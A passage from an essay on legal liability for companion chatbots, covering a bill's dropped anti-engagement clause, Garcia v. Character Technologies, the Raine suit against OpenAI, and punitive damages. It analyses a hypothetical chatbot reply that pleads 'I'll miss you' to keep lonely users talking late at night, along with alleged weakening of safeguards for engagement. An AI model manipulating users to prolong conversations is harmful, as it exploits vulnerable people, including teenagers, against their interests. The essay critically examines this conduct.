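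These duties apply whatever the company intended, and the law doesn't need to define manipulation, so a sceptic could accept its method. But the law does very little for Maya, who already knows she is talking to a machine. If she were 16 and reply B kept her up from one until three, she would go to bed an hour before the first compulsory reminder was due.

An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a companion chatbot from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use it more. Legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed. One difficulty with it was that an enjoyable companion encourages more use just by being enjoyable. But it was the only part of the bill that addressed the pressure to keep people talking, and without it a company can comply while training its model to prolong conversations.

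### Liability without a manipulator

People who sue over harm often don't need to prove manipulation. In the best-known American case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had spent months talking to characters on the app. Her claims included negligence, defective design and deceptive business practices.

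In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the claims proceed, including those for negligence and defective design, but dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She was willing to treat the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app itself rather than ideas or expressions within it. She declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the US Constitution.

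The distinction between a defect in the app and an idea within it is hard to apply to reply B, because the words "I'll miss you" look like expression, while a training process that makes a model plead with lonely people at bedtime looks more like a design. A claimant would do better to challenge the training process, as the explanation view implies, and would need the company's training records to do so.

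For this ruling, the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death. The case shows that claims about a chatbot's design can survive an early challenge without proof that anyone meant to do harm, but not that they will succeed at trial.

Intention matters again when a court considers punishment. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California over his conversations with ChatGPT running on GPT-4o. In October 2025 they amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its safeguards to increase engagement. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death.

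A claim for a defective product doesn't require deliberate wrongdoing, but California generally allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes despicable conduct in wilful and conscious disregard of other people's safety, so a claimant need not prove that the company intended harm. A model's unplanned habit wouldn't meet that standard at launch, but the company's conduct might meet it later if internal messages showed that managers knew the habit was endangering people and kept it for the sake of engagement.
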